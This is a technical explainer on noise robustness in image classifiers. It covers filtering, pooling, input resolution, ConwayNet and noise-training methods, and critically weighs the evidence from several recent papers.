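| Feature (white on black) | Brightness after a 3 × 3 mean | Brightness ÷ noise |
|---|---|---|
| Area at least 3 pixels wide and high | 1 at its centre | three times as high |
| Line 1 pixel wide | 1/3 | unchanged |
| Single pixel | 1/9 | a third as high |

Stripes that repeat every three pixels disappear because every window contains the same mixture of light and dark. Losing such fine detail matters little on a 28 × 28 digit, where strokes are usually two or three pixels wide. It matters more on a 32 × 32 photograph, where an animal's eye may be one or two pixels across.

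A mean filter is a convolution with fixed weights, so a CNN could learn one. But training only on clean images doesn't encourage this, because blurring would remove detail with no benefit. Building the filter into the architecture forces the network to work with less detail from the start. Training on noisy images can instead lead the network to learn its own averaging filters.

### Median and bilateral filters

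A median filter sorts the pixels in a window and keeps the middle one. This works very well against impulse noise, which replaces some pixels with pure black or white. Suppose impulse noise replaces 17% of the pixels on a black background, half of them with white. The median of nine pixels is then white in only about 4 windows per 10,000, while a mean filter turns the whole background an uneven grey.

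In a flat area with Gaussian noise of variance σ², the median of nine pixels has a variance of 0.17σ², compared with 0.11σ² for the mean. The median preserves long straight edges but deletes thin lines. A line one pixel wide fills only three of the nine positions in a window, so the median takes the background value.

A bilateral filter averages neighbours too, but gives less weight to those whose brightness differs from the central pixel's. A common weight is exp(−d²/(2h²)), where d is the difference in brightness and h is a chosen tolerance. With h = 0.1, a pixel on the far side of an edge where brightness changes by 0.5 gets a weight of 0.000004, so the filter hardly blurs the edge.

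The filter can do this only if the noise is weaker than the edges. At σ = 0.03, two pixels from the same flat area typically differ by 0.04 and get a weight of about 0.9, so the filter averages them almost equally. At σ = 0.2, they typically differ by 0.28 and the weight falls to 0.02, so the filter preserves much of the noise as it would an edge. Raising h restores the smoothing but also blurs real edges of similar height.

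### Why max pooling shifts values upwards

Average pooling is a mean filter that keeps one output per window. With m values in the window, the noise in the output averages zero and has variance σ²/m. Max pooling keeps the largest value instead, and noise makes that value too high on average.

Zero-mean noise raises the average output of max pooling above the clean maximum. The output is always at least the noisy value at the position with the largest clean value, and that noisy value averages to the clean maximum. The output is larger still whenever noise lifts another position above that one.

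The bias is greatest when all the clean values are equal. Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, calculated the errors for this case and confirmed them in simulations with 200,000 draws:

| Window | Average pooling: mean squared error | Max pooling: bias | Max pooling: mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 0.25σ² | +1.03σ | 1.55σ² |
| 3 × 3 | 0.11σ² | +1.49σ | 2.56σ² |
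| 4 × 4 | 0.06σ² | +1.77σ | 3.41σ² |

In a 2 × 2 window, about two thirds of the max-pooling error comes from bias. If the bias were constant, a later layer could subtract it, leaving a variance of 0.49σ², still twice that of average pooling. But the bias varies across an image. Where one clean value is far above the others, the maximum almost always comes from that position, so the bias nearly vanishes and the variance is σ².

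These formulas compare each pooled value with its clean version, so they don't measure how much of the feature pooling preserves. Suppose σ = 0.5 and the network has to distinguish a feature from a window of zeros. If the feature fills the window with the value 2, average pooling separates the two cases by 2 with noise of 0.25, a ratio of 8. Max pooling also separates them by 2, but with noise of 0.35, a ratio of 5.7.

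If the feature is a single 2 among three zeros, average pooling reduces it to 0.5, and the ratio drops to 2. Max pooling keeps it near 2 but raises the output of an empty window to about 0.5. The difference is then about 1.5 and the noise is at most 0.5, so the ratio is at least about 3. Average pooling is therefore better for features that fill the window, while max pooling can be better for isolated peaks.

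### Smaller images with less noise per pixel

Shrinking an image also averages pixels if the program filters the image before discarding any. If it drops pixels without filtering, the remaining ones keep their original noise, and fine stripes can turn into false coarse ones, an error called aliasing. Anti-aliased downsampling first averages pixels over a window about as wide as the shrinking factor.

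Resizing an image from 384 to 224 pixels per side shrinks it by a linear factor of s = 1.71. The noise variance per output pixel falls to roughly 1/s² = 0.34 of its original value, and the standard deviation σ falls to 58%. This applies to noise already in the image, such as noise from a camera sensor. If a test program resizes the image first and adds noise afterwards, σ is the same at both sizes.

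The larger image contains at least as much information, because it shows the same object with 2.9 times as many independent noisy pixels. A network that averaged over those pixels could do as well on it as on the small image. So when a network does worse on the larger image, it is probably using fine detail that the noise has spoiled.

### Testing 1,174 trained networks

Kim and colleagues looked for these effects in 1,174 trained networks from timm, a public library of image models. They measured each network's ImageNet accuracy on clean images and on images with heavy Gaussian noise (σ between 0.2 and 0.44 on the 0–1 scale). They recommend larger filters in the stem (the layer that takes the pixels as input), smaller input images, average pooling instead of max pooling, and supervised vision transformers instead of those trained with CLIP, a method that matches pictures with captions. The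 ICML 2026 abstract of *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* repeats all four recommendations with the same headline figures.

A vision transformer, or ViT, cuts the picture into square patches and uses the same matrix of weights to turn each patch into a list of numbers. The layer that does this is called the stem, and its filter is as large as a patch. Later layers exchange information between the patches.

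The evidence that smaller inputs help is strong. The paper's main table includes twelve pairs of ViTs that differ only in input size, 224 or 256 pixels against 384. In all twelve, the network with the larger input lost more accuracy under noise. In nine, it was more accurate than the other on clean images but less accurate on noisy ones. For example, an early ViT-Base dropped from 84.20% to 54.91% at 384 pixels, but only from 81.79% to 60.91% at 224.

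### Do larger patches help?

The evidence for larger patches is much weaker. Kim and colleagues rank all the networks by accuracy with and without noise, and treat a rise in rank as a sign of robustness. Their largest gain, 506 places, belongs to a ViT-Base with 32 × 32 patches. But accuracy can tell a different story from rank, as it does in this ViT-Base series, which used the same training recipe throughout:

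| Patch size | Clean | Noisy | Points lost | Share of accuracy kept | Rank, clean → noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 85.80% | 73.50% | 12.30 | 85.7% | 145 → 118 |
| 16 × 16 | 84.53% | 71.19% | 13.34 | 84.2% | 257 → 192 |
| 32 × 32 | 80.71% | 65.31% | 15.40 | 80.9% | 719 → 392 |

The network with the largest patches rose the most places in the ranking, but it lost the most accuracy and was still last of the three, as it had been on clean images.

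Its starting position explains much of this. A network with a typical loss of accuracy tends to rise in rank if it starts low and fall if it starts high. A network in 719th place can pass any of the 718 above it that lose enough accuracy, while one in 145th place can gain at most 144 places, and more than a thousand others can overtake it.

Kim and colleagues defend the measure with a calculation. If accuracy falls in a straight line as noise increases, a network's change in rank equals the number of networks it overtakes by losing accuracy more slowly, minus the number that overtake it. This is correct, but the change is calculated across all 1,174 networks and depends on how many of them started with similar accuracy. Kim and colleagues recommend comparing the rank changes of similar networks rather than interpreting one alone, but that doesn't solve the problem here because the networks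 being compared started more than 500 places apart.

Seven other pairs in the table differ only in patch size, which is 16 or 32 pixels. The network with larger patches lost fewer points in four pairs and more in three, but its accuracy under noise was lower in all seven. These results favour smaller patches if the goal is the highest accuracy on noisy images.

The theory behind the recommendation also fits ViTs poorly. Kim and colleagues prove that noise energy falls with the square of the filter size for low-pass filters, which let broad patterns through and suppress fine ones. Doubling the width of such a filter cuts the noise energy to a quarter. But a ViT need not learn low-pass filters. A 16 × 16 colour patch has 768 numbers, and ViT-Base turns it into a list of 768 numbers, so the patch layer can pass on the whole patch, noise included. A 32 × 32 patch has 3,072 numbers, so the same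 layer must discard some of that information, whether noise or detail.

Patch size also changes the number of patches. A 224-pixel image has 784 patches of size 8, 196 of size 16 and 49 of size 32. Larger patches therefore give the later layers fewer positions to compare, which may explain their lower clean accuracy.

A ResNet, a CNN with skip connections, allows a better test because its stem filter can grow without changing the spacing of its outputs. Kim and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on clean images from five smaller datasets, covering pets, everyday objects, aircraft, birds and cars. They varied the stem filter size and image resolution, and tested the networks under noise with σ between 0.1 and 0.22. Larger filters and smaller images both improved accuracy under noise, and the errors tended to fall with the square of the change, as the theory predicts. These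 results are accuracies rather than ranks, so they are stronger evidence for larger stem filters in ResNets than the ViT table is for larger patches.

### A controlled test of pooling

The same five datasets provided a direct test of pooling. An ordinary ResNet-50 has a max-pooling layer at the end of its stem. Kim and colleagues replaced it with average pooling, or with a layer that always keeps the value at one fixed position in the window, and trained five networks for each design. Their average test accuracies under noise were:

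| Dataset | Max | Fixed position | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 41.8% | 42.3% | 49.3% |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 57.2% | 56.7% | 60.8% |
| Aircraft | 27.3% | 24.7% | 43.1% |
| Birds | 26.1% | 25.6% | 26.8% |
| Cars | 42.2% | 46.9% | 51.2% |

Average pooling performed best on all five datasets. Its gain of 15.8 points on Aircraft was far larger than the standard deviation between training runs, which ranged from 3.1 to 3.6 points. Its gain on Birds was smaller than the variation between runs, so it may be due to chance.

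In flat areas, keeping the value at a fixed position in each pooling window has no bias and a smaller squared error than max pooling, yet it did worse than max pooling on three of the five datasets. This squared error doesn't account for features that fall elsewhere in the window, which a fixed position misses.

The change has little effect on clean accuracy. In the ResNet-50-D variant, average pooling in the stem changed clean test accuracy by between −1.6 and +1.1 points, while noisy accuracy on Aircraft rose from 31.5% to 44.8%. Extending average pooling to the later downsampling steps added at most 3.6 points and sometimes lowered accuracy slightly. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the stem, where the noise is still fine-grained and nearly independent from one position to the next.

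Two other variants, ResNet-50-C and ResNet-50-D, share the same stem, but in later blocks ResNet-50-D shrinks its feature maps by averaging neighboring positions, while ResNet-50-C skips positions. ResNet-50-D did better under noise on all five datasets, by 12.7 points on Cars but by only 1.3 to 4.3 on the others. Other parts of the design matter too. ResNet-50-S also skips positions but has a wider stem, and it scored 5.5% on Aircraft, compared with 26.1% for ResNet-50-C.

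### CLIP and the scale of the pixels

The fourth recommendation concerns the constants used to normalise pixels during preprocessing. The supervised ViTs in the comparison divide each colour channel by 0.5, while CLIP networks divide by 0.261 to 0.276. Noise with σ = 0.1 therefore has a σ of 0.2 when it reaches the first layer of a supervised ViT, and up to 0.38 in a CLIP network.

Kim and colleagues express this as a Lipschitz bound. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify the length of a change in its input. Suppose this factor is L for the network without its preprocessing, and the smallest divisor is s. Adding noise n to the pixels changes the network's input by a vector no longer than ‖n‖/s, so the output changes by at most

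L‖n‖/s

The limit is 0.5/0.261 = 1.91 times as high for CLIP if both networks have the same L, but they need not. Dividing by a smaller constant magnifies the picture as much as the noise, and a network can compute exactly the same function with its first-layer weights divided by 1.91. The limit is also a worst case that random noise seldom approaches.

The experiments show a real effect, but not a general one. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned networks, meaning that they continued the training of existing ones, on pictures of pets using different constants. The figures below are clean and noisy test accuracies for a CLIP network trained on the LAION-2B image collection and a supervised ViT of the same size:

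| Divisors | CLIP network | Supervised ViT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92.8% → 75.6% | 94.4% → 89.2% |
| 0.261 to 0.276 (CLIP) | 90.5% → 54.0% | 94.9% → 88.2% |
| 0.224 to 0.229 (ImageNet) | 89.5% → 51.4% | 94.9% → 87.9% |

Changing the divisor to 0.5 raised the CLIP network's accuracy under noise by 21.6 points, the largest accuracy gain in the paper, but raised the supervised ViT's by only 1.0 point. The effect seems to depend on the weights the network had before fine-tuning, because a smaller divisor that was harmful in itself should have hurt both networks. The constants also explain only part of the gap between the networks, since the supervised ViT did better with CLIP's constants than the CLIP network did with a divisor of 0.5.

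Kim and colleagues looked for other causes by replacing parts of a CLIP network with the matching parts of a supervised ViT. The best replacement raised noisy accuracy only from 58.4% to 63.8%. But this test can easily miss a cause, because parts from separately trained networks may not work together. Replacing the second block cut even clean accuracy from 90.7% to 40.7%.

The ImageNet comparison has the same problem with ranks as the patch-size comparison. Four CLIP networks fell by 74 to 158 places under noise, while four supervised ones rose by 65 to 375. But the CLIP networks' accuracy losses, 14.9 to 18.2 points, were within the supervised networks' range of 10.6 to 20.9. The CLIP networks all started in the top 182, so they had more room to fall than to rise.

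### ConwayNet: switching pixels off by their neighbours

ConwayNet, published by Cohen and Gilmore in November 2026, changes its response according to what surrounds each position, whereas a mean filter treats every position alike. Its rule comes from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, and every other cell dies or stays dead. An isolated live cell, which resembles a speck of noise, therefore dies at the next step.

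ConwayNet uses a smooth version in which "birth" needs about five active neighbours out of eight and "survival" about three. Each layer of the CNN works as follows:

1. A convolution and a tanh function produce an output z between −1 and 1, which the layer converts to an activity a = (z + 1)/2 between 0 and 1.
2. Separately, the layer looks at its input around each position and computes m, the average of the eight neighbours on a scale from 0 to 1. It leaves out the central value.
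3. Two fixed functions turn m into a birth value B, which peaks at m = 5/8, and a survival value S, which peaks at m = 3/8.
4. The layer returns (1 − a)B + aS. An inactive unit gets the birth value, an active one gets the survival value, and the rest get a mixture.

The survival function is g(m − 2.5/8) × g(3.5/8 − m), where g(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−15u)) is a smooth step from 0 to 1. The birth function has the same form with 4.5 and 5.5. With neighbours that are either fully black or fully white, they give:

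| White neighbours | Birth B | Survival S |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.056 |
| 3 | 0.056 | 0.516 |
| 5 | 0.516 | 0.056 |
| 8 | 0.009 | 0.000 |

The layer's output always lies between B and S. On an empty background both are nearly zero, so the output is too, whatever the convolution computes. A white speck has no white neighbours, so the layer suppresses it. Near a stroke, B and S differ, so the learned output a can affect the layer's output. On MNIST, Cohen and Gilmore found that the gap between B and S in the first layer averaged 8.5 times as large on the strokes as elsewhere.

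The averaging in m keeps Gaussian noise from opening these gates. At σ = 0.38, the strongest of the five standard noise levels tested, averaging eight neighbours on a black background leaves a standard deviation of about 0.08. Clipping also brightens the background by 0.15, but the CNN's first layer subtracts the image's median from m before applying the gates, which should remove most of this brightening. The remaining fluctuations are small compared with the 0.375 at which survival peaks.

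The rule has no learnable parameters, so training cannot switch it off. The noise benefit also doesn't require training to adapt to the rule's gradient. When Cohen and Gilmore blocked the gradients through m, the CNN's accuracy on noisy images was 91.8%, compared with 92.2% for the matching ordinary run.

### How much of the gain comes from blurring?

Cohen and Gilmore compared the rule with simpler filters in the same small CNN, trained on clean MNIST digits. The noisy accuracy is an average over five strengths each of Gaussian noise, impulse noise and shot noise (random variation in the number of photons that reach a sensor).

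| Design | Clean | Noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CNN | 98.9% | 76.4% |
| ConwayNet rule | 98.6% | 91.7% |
| Input blur, 90% | 98.8% | 87.2% |
| Input blur, 95% | 97.9% | 90.9% |
| Output blur, 90% | 99.3% | 81.4% |
| Output blur, 95% | 99.2% | 83.4% |
| Surround modulation | 99.1% | 86.7% |

The input blur mixes a layer's output with the average of the eight neighbours in its input. When that average has a weight of 95%, only 5% of the result comes from the learned convolution. The output blur uses neighbours in the output instead. Surround modulation, a filter modelled on the visual system, adds nearby values and subtracts those slightly farther away.

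Simply blurring the input therefore recovers most of the gain. The stronger input blur comes within 0.8 points of ConwayNet under noise but loses 0.7 points on clean images. Cohen and Gilmore attribute the noise resistance to regulating each layer by its own input, not to the Game of Life rule in particular. Surround modulation uses only the output and still recovers two thirds of the gain, so there is more than one way to achieve noise resistance.

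Another test shows where the protection comes from. Cohen and Gilmore replaced some pixels of each MNIST image with uniform noise, either on the digit or on the same number of background pixels:

| Noisy pixels | Plain CNN | ConwayNet CNN |
|---|---|---|
| On the digit | 74.4% | 60.5% |
| On the background | 67.0% | 96.3% |

ConwayNet almost ignores noise on the background, but it is more vulnerable than the plain network to noise on the digit. It does well on MNIST partly because most of each image is background.

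This also explains the results for shot noise, which leaves black pixels black because no photons arrive there. Both networks scored 85.0% on the shot-noise images of MNIST-C, a public benchmark. On its impulse-noise images, which have specks all over the background, ConwayNet scored 83.5% and the plain network 41.7%. In a graph network, which passes values between neighbouring pixels, the rule raised accuracy under Gaussian and impulse noise but lowered it under shot noise.

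### ConwayNet on photographs and in other networks

The gains are smaller on photographs, which have no empty background. On CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark version of CIFAR-10 with added corruptions, adding the rule to a wide residual network raised accuracy from 68.8% to 74.8% under Gaussian noise, from 74.5% to 79.5% under shot noise and from 76.3% to 79.2% under impulse noise. Clean accuracy rose from 91.0% to 91.8%. Accuracy improved in all five pairs of networks under each kind of noise. In this network the rule acts only on features that an ordinary convolution has already computed, which may also limit its benefit.

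In small networks, the rule usually lowers accuracy on clean images. The CNN lost about a percentage point or less on MNIST and on a dataset of handwritten letters and digits, and a few points on images of clothes and Japanese characters. MLPs lost up to five points.

For MLPs, the result depends on how long training lasts. When training stopped at the same clean accuracy on MNIST, the rule raised the accuracy of two-layer MLPs under noise by 5.2 points. But plain MLPs tend to become more resistant to noise as training continues, while those with the rule do not. With equal training time, a plain MLP scored 97.1% under noise, and one with the rule scored 85.2%. The two-layer MLPs with the rule were also 10 to 17 points less accurate than plain ones when the test blended images with uniform noise, which also lowers their contrast.

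Contrast can cause problems in the CNN too. Its first layer subtracts the median and divides by the largest remaining deviation, so that faint and bold digits look alike. On a blank grey image, this scales even the faintest noise up to full strength, so noise with an amplitude of 0.00001 opened the gates as far as noise with an amplitude of 0.1.

Cohen and Gilmore chose the rule, the input scaling and other details while working with the same families of datasets, and did not reserve a separate test set for the final evaluation. These choices are unlikely to explain the large gains on MNIST, but they could explain differences of a few points. This evidence includes no tests of ConwayNet by other groups. The input blur is simpler and provides most of the noise benefit. Cohen is the sole inventor on a pending patent application for the method, and commercial users would need a licence from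 him.

### Removing values instead of averaging them

An older design discards detail without smoothing. In *Defective Convolutional Networks*, randomly chosen positions in each early layer always output zero. These positions differ between channels but stay fixed during training and testing. Dropout instead picks new positions for every training batch and zeroes none at test time.

In the noise test on CIFAR-10, only 10% of the positions in the early layers of a ResNet-18 remained active. The network stayed accurate up to about σ = 16 on the 0–255 scale (0.06 on the 0–1 scale), twice the level at which the ordinary network began to fail. Beyond that level, its accuracy also fell more slowly than the ordinary network's.

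Setting values to zero doesn't reduce the noise in those that remain, so the explanation for mean filters does not apply. The paper argues instead that the gaps prevent later layers from detecting fine texture, so the network learns to use shapes. One test used ImageNet pictures cut into a 4 × 4 grid and shuffled, which destroys the overall shape but keeps the texture. A standard ResNet-18 still classified 84.4% of these pictures correctly, compared with 56.9% for the defective version. On pictures with altered textures and intact shapes, the defective network classified 20.2% correctly, compared with 15.3% for the standard one.

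This supports the claim that the network relies less on texture, but it doesn't prove that shape protects it from noise. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell substantially, from 95.3% to 87.7%, with 10% of the positions active. With half active, it fell to 93.4%. Doubling the channels in the defective layers raised the 10% version's accuracy to 90.5%.

The noise test used only images that every network had classified correctly without noise, so its results leave out this loss. At low noise levels, the ordinary network may still classify more of the full test set correctly. The defective network can be more accurate on that set only if noise lowers the ordinary network's accuracy by more than 7.6 points, the amount the missing values take off accuracy on clean images.

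## Noise training, noise layers and denoisers

A fixed filter averages pixels by a rule its designer chose. Noise training adds noise to the training examples, and gradient descent finds weights that keep the loss low despite the noise.

### The noise-training objective

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the N training images. Noise training minimises an average over random draws as well:

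minimise over w: (1/N) Σᵢ E[ℓ(f(w, xᵢ + n), yᵢ)]

Here w stands for the weights, xᵢ for an image, yᵢ for its correct label, n for the noise and ℓ for the loss. E means the average over all possible draws of n. Training programs estimate this average by drawing one n for each image, calculating the gradient as usual and drawing a new n the next time the image comes up. Each gradient is correct on average, and the errors from individual draws largely cancel over thousands of steps.

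For noise in the weights or activations, n goes in the corresponding place inside f. Drawing random numbers takes little time compared with backpropagation, and the trained network runs as fast as the same network trained without noise.

### Why small noise penalises sensitivity

If the noise is small, a second-order expansion describes how it changes the loss on one image:

ℓ(x + n) ≈ ℓ(x) + g·n + ½ nᵀHn

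The vector g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and the matrix H contains the second derivatives. The term g·n averages zero because n does. In the last term, the product of the noise on two different pixels also averages zero, while the square of the noise on one pixel averages σ². This leaves

E[ℓ(x + n)] ≈ ℓ(x) + (σ²/2) tr H

where tr H is the sum of the diagonal of H, one second derivative per pixel. Liu, Cheng and colleagues, in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, derive the same formula for noise throughout a network.

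A linear classifier with two classes shows what the extra term does. Let s = w·x + b be the score for the correct class and p the probability that the classifier gives it. The cross-entropy loss is log(1 + exp(−s)), and the extra term works out as

(σ²/2) p(1 − p)‖w‖²

The length ‖w‖ measures how fast the score changes when the image moves straight towards the boundary. With σ = 0.1 and ‖w‖ = 10, the penalty is 0.125 for an image on the boundary, where p = 0.5, and 0.005 for one with p = 0.99. Training can reduce the penalty by shrinking ‖w‖ or raising s, and either change increases the margin s/‖w‖, which determines how often noise flips the prediction.

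Liu and colleagues go too far when they call noise training equivalent to penalising the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can magnify a change. Their argument assumes that the loss is convex, which is false for deep networks, and it replaces the sum of the curvatures in all directions with the largest one. On CIFAR-10, the largest could be anything from 1/3,072 of the sum to all of it. A network can therefore have a low average sensitivity and still be very sensitive in one direction that random noise rarely hits but an attacker looks for.

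### Learning from images that are mostly noise

The expansion fails when the noise is heavy, but training can still succeed. *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* tests this with replacement noise, where each pixel has probability p of being replaced by a random value between 0 and 1. Unlike additive noise, this erases the original values of the pixels it replaces. The networks were MLPs with three hidden layers of 128 units, and the test images were clean.

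With 80% of the training pixels replaced, accuracy was still about 70% or more on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. With 75% replaced, when people can hardly recognise the pictures, accuracy on MNIST was between 80% and 90%. Accuracy approached chance only when almost every pixel was random.

Averaging explains how so little signal can be enough. Suppose a pixel is white in 60% of the images of one digit and 10% of another. Replacing 80% of the pixels shrinks this difference from 0.5 to 0.1. But each digit has about 5,400 training images, and averaging over them reduces the noise in the difference to about 0.006. The class averages are still clearly distinct, although the difference is hard to see in any single image.

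Under very heavy noise, the paper proves that a very wide MLP uses little else. To a first approximation, it picks the class i with the largest value of

(1/d) Σₖ xₖ(mᵢₖ − mₖ)

where xₖ is pixel k of the test image, mᵢₖ is the average of that pixel over the clean training images of class i, and mₖ is its average over all classes. This is a nearest-class-mean rule, also called a centroid rule. The proof starts from training images of pure noise. Such images are interchangeable, so the network has no basis for treating one differently from another except its label. When a faint trace of the real images returns, its first effect on the logits can depend only on the average image of each class. The number of layers and the activation function change the size of this effect but leave the rule the same.

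The theory also predicts that the signal-to-noise ratio in the logits grows in proportion to (1 − p)² × d × images per class. Going from 90% to 95% replaced pixels therefore requires four times as many training images to keep the same ratio. In a test with 97% of pixels replaced, the ratio grew with the number of images and pixels almost exactly as predicted.

In experiments with wider networks, the rule fitted the measured accuracy at about 90% replacement and above. Below that, the accuracy began to differ from the rule, so the rule does not fully explain the 70% figure. The rule also depends on the data, because the average "7" still looks like a 7 but the average photograph of a dog is a brown blur. The paper does not claim that MLPs would do as well on every dataset.

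### Should training noise match test noise?

In the same study, MLPs were trained and tested on MNIST at many combinations of replacement levels. At a given test level, the most accurate networks were those trained at about the same level. If the test level was unknown, training with about 65% of the pixels replaced gave the highest accuracy averaged over all test levels. Each network was always more accurate on cleaner test images, even if its training set contained no clean images.

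Kolesnikov and Semenova (2025), in *Internal noise in hardware deep and recurrent neural networks helps with learning*, found a similar pattern for noise in a hidden layer of 20 units. A network trained with additive noise of σ = 0.45 scored close to 90% on MNIST when tested without noise, about the same as one trained without noise, and it lost less accuracy as the noise increased. A network trained at σ = 1 reached only about 35%, and switching the noise off afterwards raised its accuracy only to about 60%, so noise this strong had also limited what the network learned.

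The network was far more robust when all 20 units received the same random number. After training with such noise, its accuracy hardly changed even under stronger noise. This is probably because training can make the weights leading to each logit add up to the same total. The noise then shifts all ten logits equally, which leaves the softmax output unchanged.

### Weight noise and the case for training harder

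Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Incorruptible Neural Networks* that networks should be trained with more weight noise than they are tested with. They scale the noise in each filter by that filter's largest weight, because analog chips map weights onto a fixed range of electrical conductance. The noise grows with the weights, so a network can't resist it by enlarging them. If a filter's weights follow a bell curve, the largest is three to four times their standard deviation, so σ = 0.07 means noise of about a quarter of that standard deviation.

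These are their accuracies for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100:

| Training σ | No test noise | Test σ = 0.03 | Test σ = 0.05 | Test σ = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.31% | 71.95% | 56.21% | 47.09% |
| 0.05 | 78.69% | 76.26% | 70.43% | 56.55% |
| 0.07 | 77.17% | 75.18% | 70.51% | 59.39% |
| 0.08 | 77.05% | 75.15% | 70.96% | 61.36% |

Noise training clearly works. At a test σ of 0.07, matched training noise raises accuracy by 12.3 points but lowers it by 2.1 points on the noise-free network. Training at 0.08 adds only another 2.0 points, which is less than the 2.6 to 2.9 points by which accuracy varied between draws of test noise. Each figure is an average over ten draws for each of three trained networks, which reduces the uncertainty but does not remove it. Jacobson and colleagues also chose when to stop each training run by its noisy test accuracy, so all the scores may be slightly too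 high. The better evidence for training with stronger noise than the test noise is that some stronger level did at least as well as the matched one at every test level they tried, though at σ = 0.02 the difference was 0.01 points.

Their theoretical argument has two steps. At a typical end point of training, the loss curves upwards on average as the weights move away, so more noise means more loss. Any upper limit on the loss at the training σ is then also a limit at a smaller test σ. An existing theorem supplies such a limit:

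loss on new images ≤ noisy training loss + h(‖w‖²/σ²)

The function h grows with its argument, so raising σ increases the first term and reduces the second. The lowest limit can therefore lie above the test level.

The limit is far too loose to settle the question. With about 11 million weights and 50,000 training images, the second term exceeds 10 at these noise levels, while guessing uniformly over 100 classes gives a loss of 4.6. Reducing the limit also does not necessarily reduce the loss.

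Their measurements on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, are more convincing. On training images, the best network at each noise level was generally the one trained at that level. On test images, the network trained at σ = 0.08 was best at every level, although it fitted the training images worst. Strong noise seems to help by limiting overfitting. This result conflicts with the MNIST study less than it appears to, because that study varied the training level in steps of five percentage points and could have missed a small benefit from slightly stronger noise.

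### Sharpness-aware minimisation and gradual schedules

Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, replaces the random change in the weights with a harmful one. At each step, the program computes the gradient g of the loss with respect to the weights, moves a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss, and computes the gradient again there:

w_new = w − η∇L(w + ρg/‖g‖)

It applies this second gradient to the original weights, with learning rate η. This favours weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss, but each step needs two gradients instead of one.

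SAM did better than random-noise training when the test noise was weak. At σ = 0.02 it reached 79.12%, against 77.65% for the best random-noise training. At σ = 0.07 its best result was 53.61%, against 61.36% for random-noise training. Increasing ρ did not help, and with ρ = 0.8, accuracy at σ = 0.07 fell to 19.02%, far worse than with no protection.

Jacobson and colleagues trace this to vanishing gradients, caused here by the perturbation rather than, as usual, by gradients shrinking as they pass back through many layers. Large steps up the loss quickly drive training towards flat regions, where the loss hardly changes in any direction and the gradient is therefore small. The weights then barely move, and training stalls before it reaches a low loss. Random noise has the same effect to a lesser degree, since most random directions are much less steep.

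The gradients were smallest early in training, so Jacobson and colleagues started with no perturbation and increased it gradually. On a quadratic schedule, the perturbation is at a quarter of its final strength halfway through the increase. Increasing it gradually raised the best result at σ = 0.07 from 61.36% to 65.27% for random noise and from 53.61% to 60.24% for SAM. The gain for random noise is twice the gain from choosing σ = 0.08 over 0.07, though the schedule also had more settings to tune.

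They then simulated two kinds of analog memory whose errors depend on the weight in more complicated ways. On the noisier one, accuracy was 65.61% with ordinary training, 74.33% with random noise on a quadratic schedule, and at most 68.42% with SAM. On the quieter one, SAM with a schedule did best, at 80.84%.

### When the noise level drifts

The noise on a chip changes with temperature and age. In *Variance-Aware Noisy Training*, Wang, Borras and colleagues (2025) trained a LeNet-5 on CIFAR-10 with activation noise of σ = 1 and found that accuracy fell when the test noise was either stronger or weaker. In the two MNIST studies, by contrast, less test noise always helped. Batch normalisation could explain the drop under weaker noise, because its stored averages would include the training noise and no longer fit once that noise weakens, but Wang and colleagues do not test this.

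Their remedy is to draw a new noise level for each training image:

σ_image ~ Gaussian with mean 0.45σ₀ and standard deviation θ

where σ₀ is the level measured on the chip and θ is usually about 0.4σ₀. A negative draw does no harm, since Gaussian noise is symmetric and only the size of σ matters. For σ₀ = 0.7 they used θ = 0.35, so only about 14% of the images received more noise than the chip produces. Accuracy at σ = 0.7 was nevertheless within half a point of fixed-level training.

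To measure robustness across noise levels, Wang and colleagues plot accuracy against σ from 0.1 to 3.0 and take the area under the curve. They divide it by the area for an ideal set of networks, each trained at exactly the noise level it is tested on. This ratio, which is not an accuracy, rose from 72.3% to 97.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 38.5% to 89.9% on Tiny ImageNet.

The gain depends on the starting level. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the share rose from 58.6% to 86.5% at σ₀ = 0.5, but only from 37.9% to 43.2% at σ₀ = 0.1. A network trained on faint noise still performs poorly under heavy noise, and the measure gives most of its weight to heavy noise. Wang and colleagues treat matched training as the best possible result, but the findings on weight noise cast some doubt on that.

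### Layers that keep adding noise

Some networks keep adding noise after training. In Random Self-Ensemble, Liu and colleagues place a noise layer before every convolution of a VGG-16, with σ = 0.2 before the first and 0.1 before the others. At test time, the network classifies each image several times with fresh noise, adds up the probabilities and picks the class with the largest total.

The network has to be trained with the noise. When Liu and colleagues added noise only at test time, accuracy on unattacked CIFAR-10 images fell to about 20%, even when they summed the predictions over many passes. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that training with noise becomes essential once the noise is about as large as the standard deviation of the values it is added to.

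He, Rakin and Fan tried to learn the amount of noise during training. Their *Parametric Noise Injection* (2019) replaces a weight or activation v with v + αη, where η is Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation as the layer's values. Each layer has its own α, which starts at 0.25 and changes by gradient descent like any weight. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, every α in a ResNet-20 fell below 0.01. The second-order formula predicts this, because noise normally increases the training loss and shrinking α is the quickest way to undo that increase.

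### What noise layers do against attacks

Both designs were meant to defend against adversarial perturbations, and their main results concern attacks. Liu and colleagues report that under a gradient attack on CIFAR-10, Random Self-Ensemble reached 86.06% accuracy and an undefended network reached 8.93%. When the attack could make larger changes, the figures fell to 34.75% and 2.19%. He and colleagues kept their noise from vanishing by combining it with adversarial training. The first layer's α then settled at 0.146, and the network scored 84.89% on clean images and 45.94% under attack, compared with 92.11% and 0% with ordinary training.

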